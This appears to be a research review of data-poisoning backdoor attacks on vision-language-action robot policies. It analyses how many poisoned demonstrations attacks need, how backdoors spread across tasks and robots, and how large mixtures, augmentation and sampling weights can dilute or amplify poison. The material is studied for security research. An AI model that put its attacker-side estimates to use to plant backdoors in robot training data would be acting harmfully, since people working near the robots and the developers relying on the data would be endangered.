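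Small differences between poisoning rates often mean little. In one experiment with a combined trigger on SmolVLA, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* reports attack success rates of 41% at a poisoning rate of 10%, 15% at 15%, 43% at 20% and 25%, and 80% at 30%. The extra poison is very unlikely to have caused the drop between 10% and 15%. Random variation between training runs is a more likely cause, so a study with one run at each rate could easily put the threshold in the wrong place.

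### Count and fraction rise together

None of these experiments separates the effect of the poison count from that of the poisoning rate, because each study kept its clean data essentially fixed. Xu and colleagues quadrupled both when they raised the rate from 0.31% to 1.25%, and Bühler and Schutera tripled both when they went from one poisoned demonstration to three.

These small counts don't show whether an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations or a fixed fraction of the dataset. One demonstration in 432 is 0.23%, the lowest nonzero rate possible in this dataset. Image triggers succeeded at 0.31%, so any minimum fraction must be at or below that rate. In a dataset of a million demonstrations, 0.31% is 3,100, so the real requirement could be anywhere from one or two to 3,100.

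Zhang and colleagues poisoned five demonstrations out of about 50, and Huang and colleagues poisoned five out of 500. The two studies used different robots, policies, planted behaviours and measures of success, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether the number of poisoned demonstrations matters more than their fraction of the dataset. Both attacks usually worked, which could suggest that the number matters more. But when Huang and colleagues tried attacks without a tuned trigger or separate training updates, the same five demonstrations worked much less often, which could suggest that a tenfold smaller fraction does weaken an ordinary attack.

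No published robot study appears to have held the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while increasing the clean data. The language-model experiments are therefore still the best direct evidence on whether the number needed stays constant, even though language models and robot policies use their training data differently.

A first robot experiment could require fairly few resources. Researchers could repeat the gripper attack with the same two poisoned demonstrations and 100, 200 or 400 clean ones. That is only a fourfold range, but a simulator could extend it by supplying many more demonstrations of the same ten tasks, from human operators or a scripted controller. The gripper measure would suit this experiment well, because a policy trained with only 100 clean demonstrations will fail many tasks even without an attack.

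To keep the number of exposures to the poisoned demonstrations from confounding the result, the researchers would have to run one version with a fixed training length and another in which training length grows with the dataset. They would also need several seeds for each setting, because results for the text triggers varied so much between runs. They should also test an unpoisoned policy with the trigger at every dataset size. A word that confuses a policy trained on 320 demonstrations may not confuse one trained on 30,000, and without this control the attack would seem to weaken simply because the policy had become better at following instructions.

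## How the number depends on the tasks covered and the behaviour sought

The gripper attack by Xu and colleagues needed only one or two poisoned demonstrations for a policy learning ten tasks. Other attacks on the same benchmark worked well only when every task had its own poisoned demonstration, and some did poorly even then. These attacks planted very different behaviours, from opening a gripper to carrying an object across the table, so the minimum number of poisoned demonstrations probably differs between them.

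### One poisoned demonstration per task

The backdoor in Zhou and colleagues' study makes the arm carry away a trigger object. They measured how often the original task failed and how far the arm progressed through the planted task. They tested three poisoning rates, equivalent to about five poisoned demonstrations per task, one per task, and one in only half of the tasks.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned demonstrations per task | Original task fails | Arm tries for the trigger object but doesn't finish | Arm completes the attacker's task |
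|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 5 | 100% | 12.9% | 84.9% |
| 2% | 1 | 99.6% | 27.5% | 66.5% |
| 1% | 1 in half of the tasks | 56.9% | 16.1% | 22.9% |

One poisoned demonstration per task was enough to make the policy fail in almost every triggered trial. Using about five instead of one barely changed the failure rate, but it raised the completion rate for the attacker's task by 18 percentage points.

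The averages at 1% closely fit the earlier observation that the backdoor worked only in tasks with a poisoned demonstration. If every triggered trial failed in that half of the tasks, those failures account for 50 of the 56.9 percentage points, and the policy failed about 14% of triggered trials in the other half. It failed about 9% of trials without the trigger, so in tasks with no poisoned demonstration it behaved almost normally even with the trigger object in view.

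The completion figures suggest that the tasks weren't entirely independent, though. If the arm never completed the attacker's task in the unpoisoned tasks, it did so in about 46% of trials in the poisoned ones. At 2% the figure was 66.5%, even though each of those tasks had just one poisoned demonstration in both cases. The five tasks may have been harder than average. Or the policy may have learned how to move the trigger object from all the poisoned demonstrations together, and learned separately for each task when to move it.

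The policy probably learned to respond to the trigger in combination with a particular scene or instruction, which would explain why the other tasks were unaffected. Competition from clean data, as in the earlier model, doesn't explain this, because the other tasks' clean demonstrations didn't contain the trigger object and so couldn't have taught the policy to ignore it.

In *SILENT DRIFT*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with an attack that makes the arm drift slightly off course as it approaches an object and miss. The attack works because the robot doesn't use new images to correct its path while it executes an action chunk, so a deviation of 1 millimetre per timestep grows to 5 centimetres over 50 timesteps. With one poisoned demonstration per task, the trigger cut the share of completed tasks by 93.2% in VLA-Adapter, a small VLA with half a billion parameters,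 and by 92.7% in π0.

When Xu, Shang and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 1%, some tasks had no poisoned demonstration and the attack became much less successful. Using more than one poisoned demonstration per task helped only marginally. They report averages over all the tasks, so it isn't clear whether the attack failed specifically in the unpoisoned ones. They attribute the drop to the policy's total exposure to the poison, which also halved.

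### Simple actions and similar tasks

Xu and colleagues point out that opening the gripper is a simple action that recurs across tasks, which may be why one or two demonstrations were enough for ten tasks in the gripper attack. Carrying a particular box to a particular place, by contrast, requires a different path from every starting position.

Simplicity explains the drift attack less well. Pushing the arm off course is also a simple change, and the trigger was a coloured mark in the image, much like the one in the gripper attack, yet five poisoned demonstrations did not easily cover ten tasks. One possible reason is that the policy has to add the drift to a normal movement that differs from task to task, while the gripper command takes a fixed value. Another is that the attack alters only the short approach to the object, so each poisoned demonstration supplies fewer altered timesteps.

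The similarity of the tasks could matter as much as the simplicity of the action. Xu and colleagues trained on LIBERO-Spatial, where every task involves putting a bowl on a plate. Results from Huang and colleagues allow a comparison with other suites. They reproduced the attack of Zhou and colleagues with five poisoned demonstrations per suite of ten tasks, so at least five tasks in each suite had none. The table gives their results for π0. The last column shows the lowest failure rate that the tasks without poisoned demonstrations could have had, assuming that five tasks had one and that every triggered trial in those five failed.

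| Suite | Task fails without trigger | Task fails with trigger | Lowest possible failure rate in unpoisoned tasks, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 5.4% | 88.2% | 76.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 7.2% | 74.4% | 48.8% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8% | 78.2% | 56.4% |
| LIBERO-Long | 18.6% | 52.4% | 4.8% |

In the first three suites, the backdoor must have spread to tasks without any poison. It spread most in LIBERO-Spatial, where the tasks are most alike. In LIBERO-Long, which has more varied scenes and objects, the result is compatible with no spread. The newer π0.5 failed at a similar rate on that suite, 54.2%. The extra object alone doesn't explain these failures, because an unpoisoned π0 failed in only 4.6% to 17.4% of trials with the object present.

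This conflicts with the test by Zhou and colleagues, in which the trigger did nothing in unpoisoned tasks. They don't say which suite or policy they used for that test. If it was LIBERO-Long, the two studies agree. But Zhou and colleagues did most of their additional analysis on LIBERO-Object, where Huang and colleagues found a lot of spread to unpoisoned tasks. The trigger objects and training settings also differed, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

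Both studies reduced the number of poisoned demonstrations and the number of poisoned tasks together. A clearer test would use ten poisoned demonstrations in total, place them in one task, five tasks or all ten, and report the results for each task. If the attack's spread between tasks does depend on their similarity, an attacker may need a certain number of poisoned demonstrations for each group of similar tasks rather than for each task, which could mean far fewer overall.

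### Breaking one task and completing another

Making a robot fail takes fewer poisoned demonstrations than making it complete a different task. Huang and colleagues tested two attacks that use ordinary data poisoning, again with five poisoned demonstrations in 500. Averaged over four VLAs and four suites, the attack adapted from Zhou and colleagues made the robot fail its original task in 80% of triggered trials but complete the attacker's task in only 13%. The attack adapted from Li and colleagues, which adds a trigger phrase to the object, made the robot fail in 78% of trials and complete the attacker's task in 15.5%.

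To find where the attacks failed, Huang and colleagues divided the attacker's task into five stages: approaching the trigger object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it, and leaving it stable at the destination. In LIBERO-Spatial, the arm nearly always approached the object, and the failures came at later stages. On OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that predicts action chunks, the success rate of the attack adapted from Zhou and colleagues fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing, and only 7.6% of trials ended with the object in place. The arm must therefore have lifted the object in at least 57% of trials. Since only half of the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, some of those lifts must have happened in the other half. The backdoor therefore made the arm begin the planted task even in some tasks without poisoned demonstrations, rather than only disrupting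 its normal behaviour there.

With the added trigger phrase, the arm released the object in about 60% of trials but left it properly placed in only 14.8%. The strict placement criterion required the object to be within about 5 centimetres of the plate's centre and almost motionless for 12 consecutive timesteps. An attacker who only wanted the robot to pick something up and let go of it would count most of these trials as successes. The same five demonstrations could therefore be enough for that goal but far too few for proper placement, even though the two behaviours differ only in the last second.

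The late failures probably result from how behavioural cloning works. Five demonstrations show only five successful paths, so a small error in the grasp can put the arm in a position that none of them contains. The policy then has little data showing how to continue the planted task, and it may revert to the usual task it learned from the clean demonstrations. Such errors have more time to accumulate in longer planted tasks.

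Attacks also succeed less often when the planted task is physically harder, even with more poison. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Zhou and colleagues trained OpenVLA to pick up either a packet of cookies or a knife. It completed the attacker's task in 62.3% of trials with the cookies but only 25.6% with the knife, which the human demonstrators had also found hardest to grasp. In another 59.0% of the knife trials, it tried to pick up the knife but didn't complete the task. Success also depended heavily on the policy. With a toxic-labelled box as the trigger, OpenVLA averaged 58.4%, compared with 97% for π0.

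### Longer sequences in AttackVLA

In their AttackVLA benchmark, Li and colleagues introduced BackdoorVLA, the attack that Huang and colleagues later adapted. It trains the policy to carry out a long action sequence when a trigger object and a trigger phrase are both present. They drew the sequence at random from the suite's own demonstrations, so the policy may already have been able to perform it and only had to learn to switch to it when triggered. They poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, about two in each task, and the arm carried out the planted sequence in 58.4% of triggered trials on average. The rate was 75.4% for OpenVLA, 51.6% for SpatialVLA and 48.2% for π0-FAST.

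The attack was weakest on LIBERO-Long, with an average success rate of 28.1%, against 81.5% on LIBERO-Object. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of its tasks, which a few poisoned demonstrations can't cover adequately. Their results for OpenVLA support the idea that this suite needs more poison:

| Poisoning rate | Approximate poisoned demonstrations per task | Success on LIBERO-Long | Average over four suites |
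|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 7.8% | 61.1% |
| 4% | 2 | 19.2% | 75.4% |
| 10% | 5 | 49.4% | 75.7% |

Besides variety, another possible reason is length, since the planted sequences on LIBERO-Long came from multi-step tasks and were longer than those in other suites. Extra poison didn't help the attack much on the other two policies either. On the same suite, the attack's success rate rose only from 17.8% to 23.0% on SpatialVLA between the lowest and highest poisoning rates, and fell from 44% to 40% on π0-FAST. SpatialVLA completed only 19% of its ordinary LIBERO-Long tasks, so it could hardly have performed a planted task of the same kind reliably, however many poisoned demonstrations it was trained on.

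As training continued, the attack's success first rose and then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy came to rely more on clean data. Further training repeats clean and poisoned examples in the same proportion, so the decline shows that training on the same demonstrations more times doesn't necessarily strengthen a backdoor. The policy may also have memorised the few poisoned demonstrations so closely that it no longer responded when the scene differed slightly.

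Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for 50,000 updates, SpatialVLA for 70,000 and π0-FAST for 5,000. They chose these lengths partly for their effect on the attack. A contributor can't choose how long a developer trains, so the same poisoned demonstrations might work less well in the developer's own run.

### Tuned triggers and control over training

The method that Huang and colleagues developed, which tunes the trigger object and controls fine-tuning, completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials with the same five poisoned demonstrations. Further tests with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial separate the effects of these two kinds of extra access:

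| Trigger object | Training | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Controlled by the attacker | 20.4% |
| Tuned | Shared updates for clean and poisoned data | 68.8% |
| Tuned | Controlled by the attacker | 86.4% |

Tuning the trigger made by far the larger difference. Handling clean and poisoned data separately added less than 18 percentage points with a tuned trigger and little with an ordinary one. An attacker who can't alter the training process might therefore still improve the attack a lot by tuning the trigger on a public model.

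That is only a possibility, because Huang and colleagues assume full access to the victim's model and didn't test a trigger tuned on a different one. Their comparison with ordinary poisoning also somewhat favours their own method. For OpenVLA-OFT, their method started from a policy that had already had 150,000 updates of clean training, while the ordinary attacks started from the general OpenVLA weights. Under the ordinary attacks, the policy therefore still had to learn its normal tasks during poisoning, and on LIBERO-Long the policy poisoned with Zhou and colleagues' attack completed only 58.2% of them.

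Like Chen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues blame the failures of ordinary poisoning on a conflict between clean and poisoned examples, and they measured this conflict. A gradient describes how a model's loss changes as its parameters change, and each training update uses the gradient to reduce the loss. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

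With shared updates, the clean and poisoned gradients conflicted in 68.1% of comparisons, and their average cosine similarity was −0.103. With Huang and colleagues' method, they conflicted in 38.0%, and the average was +0.091. The conflict under shared updates was common but mild, since −0.103 is much closer to 0 (unrelated) than to −1 (opposed).

Even a mild conflict could matter when poison is rare. Suppose that poisoned examples have an effective share α, and that g_c and g_p are the average clean and poisoned gradients, with an angle φ between them. If the gradients conflict, a small update improves the policy's performance on the poisoned examples only if

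α‖g_p‖ > −(1 − α)‖g_c‖ cos φ

With a cosine of −0.103, the poisoned gradient has to be about ten times as large as the clean one at a share of 1%, and about a hundred times as large at 0.1%. The share of poison may matter less than these ratios suggest, because the average clean gradient shrinks as the policy masters its ordinary tasks, while the poisoned gradient stays large until the policy has learned the backdoor. The conflict might then only delay the backdoor, and extra clean data would interfere mainly while the policy is still learning its ordinary tasks. In a very broad mixture that a policy never fully masters, the interference could last throughout training.

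The experiments suggest that conflict explains only part of the problem. Separating the clean and poisoned updates, without the rest of the method, raised completion from 68.8% to 74.6%. Two variants of a standard technique for removing the conflicting part of an update then lowered it slightly, to 73.4% and 72.2%. If conflict were the main obstacle, removing it should have helped more than changing the trigger object.

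### Planted tasks on real arms

Huang and colleagues also trained one π0.5 policy on four tasks with a real AgileX PiPER arm, using 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each task. The planted behaviour for every task was to put an additional blue cup on a white plate. In 80 trials with the trigger, the arm did this 46 times and failed its instructed task 72 times. In 80 trials without the trigger, it failed the instructed task 32 times.

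The attack's success rate ranged from 40%, when the instructed task was to put a toy apple in a bowl, to 70%, when it was a two-step task with the apple and a tray. Each task had 20 triggered trials, so the difference could be chance. Without the trigger, the arm completed the two-step task in only 30% of trials, so a planted task can be easier for a robot than the task it is supposed to perform.

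The attacker had the same extra access as in simulation, so these trials don't show what two poisoned demonstrations per task could do by themselves. Every task had its own poisoned demonstrations, and all eight demonstrations taught the same behaviour. No trial poisoned only some of the tasks, so it's impossible to say whether two demonstrations in total would have been enough.

Simple behaviours may not always need less poison. On the Franka arm, the gripper attack succeeded in only 20% of trials, while Li and colleagues got the same kind of policy to carry out a planted pick-and-place sequence in 50%. Both attacks used the same poisoning rate and the same blue cube, but the planted sequence also had a trigger phrase. In their simulated tests of BackdoorVLA, a phrase alone worked better than an object alone, with average success rates of 66.7% and 46.2%. On a real arm, how reliably the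 policy recognises the trigger may matter more than how simple the action is.

### Policies trained on thousands of tasks

Bühler and Schutera estimate that an attacker would need about 230 poisoned demonstrations to make up 1% of the LeRobot community collection. This estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the fraction of demonstrations that are poisoned. If the attack instead needs one poisoned demonstration per task, and each of the collection's 481 datasets contains a different task, the attacker would need 481. The two estimates differ by only a factor of about two because the average dataset has 48 demonstrations, close to the 50 per task in LIBERO.

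An attacker would need fewer poisoned demonstrations if a backdoor spread between tasks. For a policy trained on 5,000 tasks, an attack that needs one poisoned demonstration per task would take 5,000 to cover them all. If each one also compromised nine similar tasks, 500 would be enough. A behaviour identical in every task, such as opening the gripper or moving to the fixed pose that Bühler and Schutera planted, might need only a handful. But Bühler and Schutera tested a single task, so their three poisoned demonstrations don't show that a fixed pose would carry over to others.

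Attackers may have less control over coverage if a data-collection programme assigns tasks to its volunteers. If k poisoned demonstrations land at random among T equally common tasks, the expected fraction of tasks with at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^k

If an attacker's 5,000 poisoned demonstrations fall uniformly at random across 5,000 tasks, about 63% of the tasks get at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 15,000 demonstrations. An attacker who can choose the tasks can avoid repeats and cover all of them with 5,000.

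Many attacks also don't need to cover every task. Fifty poisoned demonstrations in 50 of the 5,000 tasks would compromise only 1% of them, but a robot that spends all day on one of those compromised tasks would be fully exposed.

Evidence about how far backdoors spread comes mostly from suites of ten tasks. Some of it suggests that backdoors stay specific to the details of their poisoned demonstrations. When Zhou and colleagues trained OpenVLA with a cookie packet of one size as the trigger, packets of other sizes set off the backdoor in only one combination. A phrase that opened the gripper in the training suite almost never did so in another suite. Huang and colleagues didn't test new environments or arrangements of objects.

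Training on thousands of tasks could change this, because it is meant to make policies less dependent on such details. A policy that can pick up unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar kitchens may also show a planted behaviour there, and the number of poisoned demonstrations needed would then grow more slowly than the number of tasks.

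## Dilution in mixtures of many datasets and robots

Most of the robot experiments described so far used a few hundred demonstrations from one kind of arm. Developers pretrain general-purpose policies on much larger mixtures, with up to several million demonstrations from many kinds of robot. A handful of poisoned demonstrations would be a tiny fraction of such a mixture, and most of the clean data would show different arms, cameras and rooms from those in the poisoned demonstrations.

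### What the mixtures contain

The best-known mixture, *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), pools 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. A later version has 2.4 million recordings, but only 1.4 million show real robots handling objects, according to *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025). The rest include simulations, navigation and recordings of people. Four kinds of robot supply over 85% of the real demonstrations, while many others appear in only one or two datasets.

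Developers usually train on a selection of the available datasets. In *Octo*, Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained the policy of that name on about 800,000 demonstrations from 25 of the datasets, leaving out those that were too repetitive or specialised, or that had no camera images. In *SmolVLA*, Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025) instead used 481 community datasets from hobbyists and small laboratories, the same ones that Bühler and Schutera later used for their projection.

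| Mixture | Demonstrations | Datasets | Largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 800,000 | 25 | Three datasets supply 51% of training examples |
| OpenVLA | 970,000 | 27 | Three datasets supply 39% of training examples |
| SmolVLA | 22,900 | 481 | The average dataset has 48 demonstrations |
| ABot-M0 | Over 6 million | 6 | One dataset supplies 67% of the data |

The smallest datasets in the Octo and OpenVLA mixtures each supply less than 0.1% of the training examples. These shares depend on sampling weights as well as the amount of data.

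*ABot-M0* (2026) describes its mixture as the largest non-private collection at the time, with over 9,500 hours of recordings from more than 20 kinds of robot. Several later mixtures draw on the same public sources. Both *Qwen-VLA* (2026) and *REKI* (2026) list DROID and BridgeData V2, for example, so one poisoned public dataset could reach several policies. The survey *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026) says Open X-Embodiment remains one of the most widely used sources for pretraining, but not every new mixture relies on it. The mixture in *Rho* (2026) is mainly data from two-armed robots and includes only a small part of Open X-Embodiment. *ABC-130k*, which its publisher calls the largest open-source dataset of human-controlled robots, comes entirely from one type of two-armed station.

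Community recordings are also entering these larger mixtures. *PDRVLA* (2026) combines selected LeRobot community data with large datasets from laboratories and companies. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in its format. The datasets vary greatly in size. Three datasets from KUKA industrial arms contain 419,784 demonstrations, while 5,161 datasets from the low-cost SO-100 arm contain 78,510, or about 15 each.

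### From 320 demonstrations to a million

Bühler and Schutera got their estimate of about 230 poisoned demonstrations for the community collection by rounding their three in 323 to 1%. At 15 demonstrations per dataset, an attacker would have to upload the equivalent of 15 typical SO-100 datasets. If the attack depends on the number of poisoned demonstrations rather than their share of the data, three are still enough and would easily fit into one such dataset. Bühler and Schutera call it an open question whether the number or the share matters.

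Even the figure of 230 depends on a rough estimate of the minimum. Bühler and Schutera tested one and three poisoned demonstrations but not two. If two would have been enough, the required fraction would be about 0.6%, and the projection would fall to about 140. The projection also applies a result from one training stage to another, because Bühler and Schutera poisoned the data for fine-tuning a policy on one task, whereas Shukor and colleagues used the community collection for pretraining.

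Curation might also remove this particular poison. Because many contributors' instructions were vague or missing, Shukor and colleagues had a vision-language model write new ones from sample images and the original text. The new instructions would probably not include an invented trigger word. *REKI* describes discarding demonstrations in which almost nothing moves, which would probably remove poison made from one repeated image and one fixed pose.

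For a mixture of a million demonstrations, the projections range from three poisoned demonstrations to hundreds of thousands. The table uses the composition of Open X-Embodiment, where O'Neill and colleagues count 527 skills and 160,266 tasks. It assumes that three poisoned demonstrations are enough for each skill or task when the attack needs separate ones.

| What the attack needs | Poisoned demonstrations in a million |
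|---|---|
| Three in total | 3 |
| Three for each of 22 kinds of robot | 66 |
| Three for each of 60 datasets | 180 |
| Three for each of 527 skills | 1,581 |
| 1% of the mixture | 10,000 |
| Three for each of 160,266 tasks | 480,798 |

The last figure is nearly half the mixture, because the average task has only about six demonstrations. Many of these tasks are probably close variants of one another, so a backdoor might spread between them as it did within some LIBERO suites. The figures for robots, datasets and skills are far below 10,000, so a large mixture could need much less poison than a fixed fraction implies, even if a backdoor had to be planted separately for every robot.

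For the community data, by contrast, three poisoned demonstrations per dataset would total 1,443 across the 481 datasets, over six times the 1% figure, because the datasets are so small. A per-dataset rule can therefore require fewer or more poisoned demonstrations than a fixed fraction, depending on how finely the mixture is divided.

Three demonstrations in a million is 0.0003%, about a thousandth of the lowest poisoning rate in the robot experiments. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models at an even lower rate, 0.00016%, but used 250 documents. In a training run as long as OpenVLA's, three demonstrations would still supply about 1,870 poisoned windows, compared with at least 370 in Bühler and Schutera's experiment. But each update with a poisoned window would also include about 2,000 clean ones, and the policy would have more opportunity to forget between exposures.

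### Mixtures that multiply the poison

Enlarging a mixture can also copy its poisoned demonstrations. Ji and colleagues took 550,000 demonstrations from 16 Open X-Embodiment datasets and produced versions of them with other robots. Their software removes the original arm from each image, replays the movement on a different simulated arm, and inserts that arm into the scene. This produced 4.4 million demonstrations, about eight for each original.

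An object used as a trigger would normally stay in the scene, and the planted movement would be replayed along with everything else. One poisoned demonstration could therefore become about eight, on several kinds of robot arm, with no extra work by the attacker. The clean demonstrations multiply too, so the poisoned fraction stays about the same.

The *ABot-M0* mixture includes both Open X-Embodiment and this expanded version. If three poisoned demonstrations were in the 16 source datasets and passed every filter, about 27 versions of them could end up among the six million demonstrations. That is 0.00045%, a higher share than three in the original million, even though the mixture is six times larger.

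The copies would be less useful to an attacker than 27 independent recordings, because they show the same objects in the same places. But they would vary the arm, which an attacker with one robot can't easily do. Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenVLA and π0 on the expanded data improved their success rates by 24% to 45% on combinations of arm and gripper that the policies hadn't trained on. They suggest that the policies rely more on the gripper's position relative to the object and less on what the arm looks like. A backdoor in the source data might become less dependent on one arm in the same way, though Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

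### Which clean data dilutes the poison

If the poisoned fraction does matter, it isn't obvious which fraction to use. Suppose someone contributes 50 demonstrations, three of them poisoned, to a mixture of a million. The poison is 0.0003% of the mixture but 6% of that contributor's dataset. Most datasets in Open X-Embodiment show one robot in a fixed setting, and Ji and colleagues warn that policies may learn these combinations of robot and scene. If a policy learns to distinguish the contributor's room, its actions there may depend mainly on those 50 demonstrations.

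A simple formula illustrates the difference. If a clean demonstration from another dataset counts only a fraction s as much as one from the same dataset, the poison's share is in effect

k / (n + sN)

where k is the number of poisoned demonstrations, n the size of the contributor's dataset and N the number of demonstrations in the other datasets. With s = 0, the share is 6%. With s = 0.001, it is about 0.29%, close to the lowest rate tested on robots. Only with s = 1 does it fall to 0.0003%. Nobody has measured s for a robot policy, and it probably differs for every pair of datasets.

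Differences between robots could therefore both help and hinder an attacker. If the policy learns separately from each robot's data, clean data from other robots does little to weaken the backdoor, but the backdoor is also likely to stay confined to the poisoned robot. If the policy shares what it learns across robots, the backdoor may spread further, but more clean data also acts against it.

### What may confine a backdoor to one robot

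Developers usually rescale each dataset's actions separately, so that the numbers fall in a similar range for robots with large and small movements. O'Neill and colleagues did this, then converted the policy's output back according to the robot it was controlling, so the same output might move a small arm 1 centimetre and a large one 5 centimetres. They also didn't align the axes across datasets, and actions represented positions in some datasets and velocities in others. They warn that the same action vector can therefore cause very different motions on different robots.

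This should matter a lot for a backdoor that needs a precise path, such as carrying an object to a particular place. It matters less for one that only has to make a task fail, since a wrong movement would still be wrong on another robot. The gripper may be an exception even for targeted attacks. Ghosh and colleagues aligned its commands across all of Octo's datasets, so that 1 always means open and 0 means closed. A planted command to open the gripper, like the one Xu and colleagues used, would mean the same thing on every robot in that mixture.

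Newer mixtures often remove more of these differences between robots. *ABot-M0* describes converting all actions to changes in the gripper's position and orientation, measured relative to the gripper. It also treats each single-arm robot as the right arm of a two-armed robot, with zeros for the missing left arm. A movement planted in single-arm demonstrations could then carry over to the right arm of a two-armed robot more easily than in the original Open X-Embodiment format.

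Bühler and Schutera's planted pose would probably transfer poorly to other arms, because it consists of target positions for one arm's six joints. Ghosh and colleagues would have excluded it from Octo's mixture, because they removed datasets that didn't record actions as changes in the gripper's position.

The output layers that produce actions, known as the action head, can also differ between robots. To use Octo on a two-armed robot, Ghosh and colleagues replaced its action head and trained a new one. This would discard anything the old head had learned about a planted movement. The rest of the network might still respond to the trigger, but the new head would have learned from clean data how to turn that response into actions. Some policies could instead receive a label that identifies the robot, and might learn to produce the planted behaviour only when that label is present.

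Differences in camera position are another barrier to poisoning. O'Neill and colleagues chose one main view from each dataset, but the cameras' positions still varied widely. In the gripper attack, moving the trigger mark from the corner of the image to the centre almost stopped the backdoor from working, so a view from another robot's camera could have the same effect. A trigger word avoids this problem as long as the developer keeps the original instructions.

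### Evidence that skills transfer between robots

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn skills from another robot's demonstrations. They used RT-2-X, a policy with 55 billion parameters, to control a Google robot. The test tasks involved objects and skills missing from the Google robot's own data but present in the Bridge dataset, which people recorded on a smaller arm, the WidowX.

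| Training data | Success on the Google robot |
|---|---|
| Google robot only | 27.3% |
| Nine kinds of robot, without Bridge | 42.8% |
| Nine kinds of robot, with Bridge | 75.8% |

About two-thirds of the improvement depended on the Bridge data. A large policy can therefore learn a behaviour from demonstrations on one robot and perform it on another, even when their action scaling and cameras differ. The policy's size also mattered, since a smaller version with 5 billion parameters succeeded only 14.5% of the time, or 44.4% with a short history of images.

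Results for Octo are less encouraging for an attacker who hopes to reach other robots. In tests on the WidowX arm, the small version of Octo, with 27 million parameters, succeeded in 85% of trials on familiar tasks but 5% on skills missing from that arm's data. It flipped a cup on its side in 10% of trials and never put a block in a slot. The other robots' data still helped with ordinary tasks. In a separate comparison, the small Octo succeeded in 83% of trials after training on the full mixture and 43% after training on Bridge alone.

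These two comparisons suggest that general competence transfers between robots more easily than a new skill does. A backdoor that breaks a task or opens the gripper may need little more than a general response to the trigger. A backdoor that makes the robot do an unfamiliar task would need a new skill to transfer, which worked well in RT-2-X but hardly at all in Octo. The policies differed in size, design and training data, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

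Pretraining on data from more robots doesn't always improve a policy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, pretrained otherwise similar policies on increasingly varied data, then fine-tuned them on five demonstrations for each LIBERO task. When they held the vision-language part of the model fixed during fine-tuning, the policy pretrained only on Open X-Embodiment data succeeded in 77.3% of trials. Adding data from other real robots lowered this to 73.8%, and adding data from simulated robots lowered it to 72.1%. When they fine-tuned the whole model, the success rates were closer together, at 86.4%, 84.0% and 83.7%.

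The lower scores show that data from different robots can interfere. If clean data from other robots disrupts ordinary skills, it might also disrupt a planted behaviour, especially one supported by only a few demonstrations. But every pretrained policy did better than one trained from scratch, which scored 66.9% when the vision-language part was fixed and 81.9% when it was not. The robots' data evidently affected shared parts of the model, so differences in format don't completely isolate each robot.

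Transfer of ordinary skills is only indirect evidence about backdoors, which could transfer between robots more or less easily than skills do. The Bridge dataset contains tens of thousands of demonstrations, and the Google robot received an instruction to perform the task. A backdoor may have only a few poisoned demonstrations to teach the policy to respond to a trigger, often against the instruction. But many backdoors need only one simple action, and clean data seldom teaches a policy how to respond to a rare trigger.

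### Poisoning the mixture itself

No published experiment appears to have planted a few poisoned demonstrations in a large pretraining mixture and tested the resulting policy. The recent attacks by Huang and colleagues poisoned only small fine-tuning datasets.

The closest work is INFUSE, an attack on policies before their developers release them. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors using LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and fine-tuned the policies on clean data as a user would. They found that clean fine-tuning may weaken a planted behaviour or largely preserve it, depending on how the attacker planted it.

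One of their tests also gives some direct evidence of transfer between robots. They fine-tuned a poisoned policy on clean Bridge data, and the trigger still caused most tasks to fail on a simulated WidowX, a different arm from the one used in LIBERO. But their attacker controls the base model and chooses which parts to train, which a contributor of demonstrations can't do. They also measured task failure rather than completion of a planted task, so the result doesn't show that a specific movement would transfer.

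Researchers could test dilution directly with Octo's training setup by planting the same few poisoned demonstrations in the Bridge data, then training one policy on Bridge alone and another on the full mixture. The full mixture has about 13 times as many demonstrations, and most of the extra ones come from other robots. Testing the trigger on the WidowX arm would show whether those robots' data weakens the backdoor, and testing it on other arms would show whether the backdoor spreads. Ghosh and colleagues report that pretraining the larger version of Octo took 14 hours on a cluster of specialised chips, so a well-equipped laboratory could repeat the comparison with several poison counts and random seeds.

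## How sampling weights raise the share of a small dataset

Developers seldom sample the datasets in a mixture in proportion to their size, because one or two large datasets would then supply most of the training examples and the policy would rarely train on the less common robots and tasks. Many therefore sample small datasets more heavily. Any poisoned demonstrations in those datasets then make up a larger share of the training examples than of the demonstrations in the mixture.

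A dataset's amplification is its sampling weight divided by its raw share of the data:

A = w / (n/N)

where w is the sampling weight, n the number of demonstrations in the dataset and N the number in the whole mixture. If k of the n demonstrations are poisoned and all demonstrations are equally long, the effective share of poison is A × k/N. An amplification of 10 raises that share as much as planting ten times as many poisoned demonstrations would.

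### Weights that developers choose by hand

According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), developers still usually set mixture weights by rules of thumb. For Octo, Ghosh and colleagues started from the relative sizes of the datasets, doubled the weight of the more diverse ones, and reduced or removed repetitive ones. The three largest weights were each 17.0%. The OpenVLA team reused Octo's weights for most of its mixture, as *OpenVLA* explains, so one group's judgement largely set the shares in two widely used policies.

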